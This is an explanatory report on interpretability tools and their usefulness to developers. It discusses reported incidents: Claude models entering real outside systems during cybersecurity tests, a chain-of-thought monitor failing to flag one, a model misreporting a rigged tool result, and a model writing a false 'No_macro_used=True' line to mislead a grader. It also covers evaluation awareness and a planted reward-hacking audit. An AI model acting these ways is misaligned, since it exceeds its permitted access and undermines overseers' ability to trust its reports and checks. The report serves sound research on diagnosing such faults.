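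*Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, an April 2026 news article in Transformer, reports that in about 29% of transcripts, internal tools suggested that Claude Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested, though it did not write this in its reasoning.

### Evidence in Anthropic's incident assessment

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access. Anthropic's explanation of why they did so draws partly on the models' internal activity, but mostly on transcripts and experiments with edited transcripts.

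Anthropic's researchers read the models' written reasoning, asked follow-up questions at different points in the transcripts, and reran the models from edited transcripts. They also read activations using NLAs and a "template lens", which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. Anthropic trusts the written reasoning and follow-up answers most because its researchers have the most experience interpreting them, even though both depend on the model reporting its reasons accurately.

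In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to act as they did because they believed they were in a simulation. In September, it said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their statements.

Behavioural experiments provided much of the evidence for this change. Researchers showed the tool outputs from Claude Mythos 5's incident, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems, whereas the model had clearly said so about only 1% during the incident. In another experiment, stronger signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to say that it might be, but did not clearly change what the model did. Its main course of action changed only when researchers told it unambiguously that it was dealing with a real system.

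A second model responded differently. When researchers inserted a statement that the situation was real into its reasoning, it stopped in every rerun, compared with 5.5% of unedited reruns. This suggests that what the model wrote about its situation influenced its actions, at least at that point in the transcript.

The internal evidence was weaker. Mythos 5 explicitly described its surroundings as simulated while taking 234 actions, and for 44 of them (19%), NLA descriptions indicated that something was real. This is hard to interpret without knowing how often such descriptions appear when the surroundings really are simulated. The template lens analysis did have a control of this kind, and words such as "perhaps" registered at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that described the surroundings as simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched sentences. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive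 on their own, but weak evidence that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state.

Some NLA descriptions also included phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated, so the phrase may describe that text rather than a hidden motive.

A model's written reasoning can also mislead. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify its surroundings as simulated.

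## Making explanations usable for developers

A usable explanation arrives in time, fits the developer's budget, and changes what the developer does next. The deadline depends on the job. A team repairing a recurring fault can wait a week, but a monitor meant to stop an agent from deleting files has to finish before the next tool call. Even a correct explanation isn't usable in this sense if the developer would have taken the same step without it.

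Two investigations of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic carried out before releasing the model in February 2026, come fairly close to this standard.

### A reply in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model gives the example of a distressed user who wrote that they were drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room. The message was entirely in English, but the model replied in Russian.

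The model still replied in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka", the most obvious possible trigger, to "champagne". The researchers also read the activations at each token with an early natural language autoencoder (NLA), which the system card calls an activation oracle. At the word "next", well before "vodka", the NLA's description included "the text opens with Russian", and a sparse autoencoder feature for Russia became active. At "sitting", also before "vodka", the NLA described the message as broken English that someone had probably translated from Russian.

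The description at "next" was literally false, because the text opened in English. It was still useful because the same theme kept recurring. The researchers took five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and searched the NLA descriptions for the names of languages. The name of the reply's language appeared long before the reply began. Other foreign languages hardly appeared, so the NLA wasn't just mentioning languages at random.

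A model that looks for a user's "real" language might have learned to do so from faulty training data. If someone translated Russian prompts into English but left the answers in Russian, a model trained on these pairs would learn to guess the original language from faint traces in the English and answer in it. The researchers later found such pairs in the training data.

This meant the developers had to repair the data, because an instruction to reply in the user's language would have left the cause in place. The matching pairs are strong circumstantial evidence, but retraining the model without them and counting the language switches would be a more decisive test. It is unclear how much time the NLA saved.

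### A reported 491 when the tool returned 492

In automated tests, Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported a tool's result when that result was wrong or surprising. In one test, the user asked the model to run code to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The system prompt said that users couldn't see tool outputs, but told the model to report results accurately. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned 492.

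Sparse autoencoder features related to bugs and deception were active, so Anthropic investigated whether the model had meant to deceive the user. The NLA descriptions suggested instead that the model had worked out 491 while reading the problem and later used this stored answer rather than the tool's result. They also mentioned deception, but only from the point where the model misreported the answer.

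An attribution graph supported this account. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active on the user's problem, before the model called the tool, and a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's output. Both features influenced the answer, but the one for 91 had the stronger effect.

The model seemed to represent the mismatch once it had written 491. At the next token, an NLA description read "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it produced replies such as "hmm, are you sure?" Anthropic concludes that the stored answer caused the misreport, and that the model then recognised its report as misleading.

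Someone who looked only at the deception features could easily have accused the model of lying. The features were real, but they became active too late to have caused the number, though they may have affected what came afterwards. The graph explains why the model wrote "491", but not why it finished its reply without correcting the report, even though it seems to have represented the mismatch by then.

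Each explanation calls for a different response. If the model had planned to deceive, the developers would need to look for deception elsewhere. If a stored answer outweighed the tool's, they could train the model to point out such conflicts. They could easily test this second explanation by giving the model a calculation too long to do without written steps. The model would have no stored answer to compete with the tool's, so it should report the rigged result.

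The two published accounts put the tools in different orders. In the February system card, sparse autoencoder features raised the suspicion of deception and the graph removed it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, writing in May, present the NLA as the source of the hypothesis and the graph as the check. The case shows that the tools can support one another, but not which would have led a developer to the answer fastest.

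### Cheap readings first, expensive tests later

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues draw a workflow from the 491 case: use NLAs to propose a cause, then test it with other methods, which may take more work. A developer following this workflow would first sample the response several times, because a single odd reply may be due to chance. Next, they would read the NLA explanations at a few positions before the decision and note recurring themes. They would then choose the test that takes the least work and could prove the proposed cause wrong.

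That test often doesn't involve the network's internals. In the Russian case, it was a one-word edit to the prompt, followed by a look at the training data. An attribution graph makes more sense when the proposed cause is a hidden intermediate step, such as the stored 491, that editing the prompt can't easily isolate. If the graph supports that cause and a lot depends on it, the developer can then test it by changing the activations.

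Sometimes an explanation doesn't change what a developer should do. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was instructed not to use macros in a task. It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. NLA descriptions described this line as a trick to mislead the grader. That is alarming, but anyone who read the script could already see that the line was false, and the grading had to improve either way. The explanation is useful to developers only if deliberate deception requires a different fix from carelessness.

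### What the methods cost

Each method has a one-off cost, which someone has to pay for every model, and a further cost for every decision it explains.

| Method and model | One-off cost | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|
| NLA for Gemma 3 27B | 576 GPU-hours for the last stage of training | Up to 500 generated tokens per position |
| Cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B | About 210 GPU-hours | About two hours of expert work per prompt |
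| Cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 9B | About 3,840 GPU-hours | About two hours of expert work per prompt |
| Jacobian lens for GPT-2 medium | About 40 minutes on one small GPU | Under 2% more computation for a list of 1,000 words at five layers |

The GPU-hours are for Nvidia's H100, a processor that many AI companies use for training. The NLA figure covers a run that took a day and a half on 16 H100s, but not the earlier supervised stage. The transcoder figures are rough estimates by the researchers who developed attribution graphs. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, the smaller transcoder would cost about $630 and the larger one about $11,500. The larger estimate is for a model with 4.5 times as many parameters, and it also assumes 2.5 times as many features and three times as much training text.

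Storage can be a bigger obstacle than computation. Lindsey and colleagues report that saving activations from every layer of a one-billion-parameter Llama model takes more than 130 terabytes for a billion tokens. Most researchers therefore save a small batch at a time and replace it as training goes on.

An NLA's verbaliser writes up to 500 tokens to describe each position, so describing every position in a 1,000-token response can take up to 500,000 tokens. At three words for every four tokens, that is 375,000 words, or about 26 hours of reading at 240 words a minute. In practice, another language model has to search or summarise the descriptions. A developer could instead read the descriptions for only 50 positions, which total at most 25,000 tokens, but might miss the position that matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer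 than about 10,000 tokens, and many agent runs are longer than that.

A computer can produce an attribution graph quickly, but an experienced person needs about two hours to interpret it, according to a podcast by people who work on the tools. If only a quarter of graphs give satisfying insight, as Anthropic's researchers estimated for Claude 3.5 Haiku, each success takes about eight hours of expert work on average. A company might spend that long on a serious incident, but not on every mistaken refusal.

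**The Jacobian lens.** This is the only one of the three that looks cheap enough to run all the time. With d for the width of the residual stream and V for the size of the vocabulary, decoding one layer at one position takes about 2d² + 2dV operations. Running a model with L layers takes about 24Ld² operations per token, so decoding K of its layers adds a share of

K(d + V) / (12Ld)

One engineer calculated the extra computation for GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, a width of 1,024, 24 layers and a vocabulary of about 50,000. Decoding a single layer adds 17% to the computation, and decoding all 24 takes four times as much computation as running the model. Nearly all of the extra computation comes from scoring every word in the vocabulary.

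A developer can monitor only C words chosen in advance. The software then calculates one direction for each word and layer, and compares the residual vector with only those directions. This reduces the added share of computation to KC / (12Ld), or 1.7% for 1,000 words at five layers. For a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, it would be less than 0.1%. The engineer's timings on GPT-2 medium also included a fixed delay of about 1.2%, however short the list was.

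If a monitor checks only a short list of words, it should use their raw scores rather than apply the softmax to that list alone. The softmax would make the listed words' probabilities add up to one, so if every word on the list were violent, even a question about the weather in London would seem full of violence.

The engineer also found that the lens predicted GPT-2 medium's next token less well than the simpler logit lens, as another test on GPT-2 had. Adding a multiple of the original vector to the lens's output improved the predictions at every layer:

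J(ℓ)h + λh

This mixes some of the logit lens back in. At layer 12, the mixture scored 0.294, compared with 0.275 for the logit lens alone. The mixing may not be necessary for larger models. There is also work to do after producing a reading, since someone has to decide how to respond when the word "bomb" ranks highly in a conversation about a film.

### What developers can use now

Developers can do much of this with existing tools. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced circuit-tracer, an open library that produces attribution graphs for open models. Users can annotate a graph, change the value of a feature and see how the output changes. According to the library's page, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, circuit-tracer can run Gemma 2 2B on the free 15-gigabyte GPUs on Google Colab.

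The library supports models of up to 14 billion parameters if someone has trained transcoders for them. A later version can trace influence on the difference between two logits, so a developer can ask directly why the model produced "Sorry" rather than "Sure".

Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of open models, runs the same software in a browser. Users had generated more than 7,000 graphs there by the time of a review of the method by Lindsey and colleagues. Lindsey and colleagues note that findings on such small models are often less exciting than those on Haiku. Researchers can also upload graphs made with other methods or models. For people with few GPUs who want to train their own transcoders, the site points to a library from the research group EleutherAI.

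Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) came with training code, trained NLAs for several open models, and a demonstration on Neuronpedia. Each NLA is built for one layer of one model. It also seems to work on fine-tuned versions of that model, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues didn't study this carefully. A company that has fine-tuned one of these models for customer service might be able to use the released NLA instead of training its own.

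*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for people who don't write code. It shows the logit lens as a grid of words, with a row for each token and a column for each layer. The user patches an activation by dragging a cell from one prompt's grid to another's. The models run on shared research servers and range from GPT-2 to the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which is far larger than most developers could run themselves.

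| Tool | What a developer needs | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| circuit-tracer | An open model, trained transcoders and a GPU | Up to 14 billion parameters |
| Neuronpedia | A browser | Only the models it hosts |
| Released NLAs | The matching open model and enough GPU memory | One layer, with some false claims |
| PatchLens | A browser | One patch at a time, on models the servers offer |

Software can also do part of the two hours of labelling. One method, probe prompting, generates short test sentences about each concept in the original prompt, such as "A city in Texas, USA is Dallas", and records which word activates each feature most. It then groups features that behave alike and names each group. For the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Gemma 2 2B's graph had a replacement score of 0.72, or 0.57 counting only the features in the named groups. The method failed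 on a French prompt when the test sentences were in English, and its developer hasn't yet checked the groups with interventions. Another open pipeline clusters neurons instead and uses a language model to write a short label for each cluster.

Businesses are interested too. *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026) introduces a podcast from the trade publication Risk.net in which two quantitative analysts at Barclays discuss their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability. A buyer of any commercial tool should ask where it gets its data, because software that reaches a closed model through an ordinary API can log prompts, outputs and tool calls but can't read activations.

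That limit excludes most customers of closed models such as Claude, and the published NLA code doesn't help them. They can edit prompts and rerun them, or ask the provider to investigate. The company that owned the model diagnosed the Russian reply and the misreported 491, and in the Russian case it also owned the training data.

### Models built to be explained

Developers use all these tools to try to understand a network that nobody designed to be readable. The alternative, which Barez and colleagues call "interpretability by design", is to train the network so that its parts are easier to understand from the start.

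Concept-based models, such as those from the company Guide Labs, pass information through units that stand for concepts people can name, so every logit splits exactly into separate contributions. A developer can read these contributions without a transcoder or two hours of labelling, and can also set a concept to zero to see what changes.

The work shifts to training, when someone has to choose the named concepts and provide examples of them. Even if named concepts account for the whole logit, their sum doesn't explain why a concept such as "missed payments" was active for an applicant who had never missed one. To find out why, the developer has to look at the earlier layers, which may be as hard to read as those of any other model.

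Weight-sparse training makes a model's connections easier to follow by forcing most weights to zero. A neuron in an ordinary model might read from all 8,192 numbers in the residual stream. If sparse training leaves a neuron with only eight nonzero input weights, a developer who wants to know why it fired has eight inputs to check. Tracing back through two such steps gives at most 64 routes, compared with about 67 million when every connection is present. Neuronpedia hosts a viewer for one of these models, which Gao and colleagues trained at OpenAI.

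A model with so few connections has fewer ways to compute things. Gao and colleagues found that making the weights sparser reduced capability, although larger models offered a better trade-off. They had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, roughly a thousandth of the number in a 70-billion-parameter model. For now, this makes weight-sparse models better suited to research than to products.

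Readability may not always require this large a trade-off. Cammarata's retrained version of the image classifier InceptionV1 had far more readable neurons at the same size because of a better architecture. A fair comparison for a concept-based language model is an ordinary model trained on the same data with the same amount of computation. Developers considering a concept-based model should ask for this comparison, since a small loss of accuracy might be acceptable for loan decisions but not for writing code.

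### Do explanations help people find faults?

No published controlled study seems to have tested whether explanations based on a language model's internal activity help developers find or fix faults faster. A few studies have each tested only part of this question.

Lincroft and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 61 people who had no background in AI research. Participants used either PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to how transformers are built, and then answered 13 questions about how language models work. The PatchLens group averaged 7.44 correct answers, and the Transformer Explainer group averaged 8.66. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more, so PatchLens might have been clearly worse or about as good, but it is unlikely to have been much better.

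PatchLens users explored more, with 21 of 32 running prompts of their own, compared with one of 29 in the other group. They also rated their understanding slightly higher (3.45 out of 5 against 3.30), despite answering a smaller share of the questions correctly. The differences in ratings and correct answers are too uncertain to prove that hands-on tools make people overconfident, but they are a reason to measure what developers get right as well as how helpful they find a tool. Lincroft and colleagues cite earlier research in which machine learning practitioners trusted the output of other interpretability tools too much.

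In an earlier workshop for the same project, thirteen philosophy graduate students tried the logit lens on questions of their own. Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting, but the students had much more trouble designing an experiment to test whether it was a general pattern. Developers know more about software, but they face the same problem when they have one suggestive reading and need to decide whether to retrain a model.

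*AgentStepper* (2026) tested a debugger that lets people step through an agent's actions and see each change it makes to the code. People with the debugger had a median score of 67% on understanding what an agent had done, compared with 64% for people without it, and scores varied widely within both groups. The debugger doesn't read activations, but it can expose a fault much like the misreported 491. In one case, a tool call returned a success message although the agent's change had never reached the code, and the record of changes made this easy to see.

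*Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) is closer to the design needed. Its 21 participants chose repairs for real transformer faults, with an automatic diagnosis in some cases and only logs and model outputs in others. The study recorded whether the repairs were correct, how confident the participants were and how long they reported taking. However, the faults were in the programs that run transformers, such as an error in how attention ignores certain tokens. A model can wrongly refuse a request because of what it learned in training, even when the program running it is correct.

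Finding the cause of an error also doesn't guarantee that a developer can fix it. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested methods including steering and activation patching, and concluded that they could not correct a language model's errors even though the model's internal representations were nearly perfect. A developer in that position knows the right information is in the network but has no way to get it into the answer.

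The most direct evidence that internal tools speed up an investigation comes from the trial in which AI agents investigated the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that exploited reward models' biases. Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data found the root cause 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. The agents with an NLA still failed at least 85% of the time, even though the model's creators had planted a single underlying cause.

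One open problem that Lindsey and colleagues list is measuring how long it takes to get from noticing a new behaviour to a correct, tested hypothesis about it. A trial could give developers models with known faults to repair. All the developers could edit prompts and search the training data, and a randomly chosen half would also get NLAs and attribution graphs. The researchers would compare how long each group took to make a repair that worked on new prompts, including time spent on explanations that turned out to be wrong.
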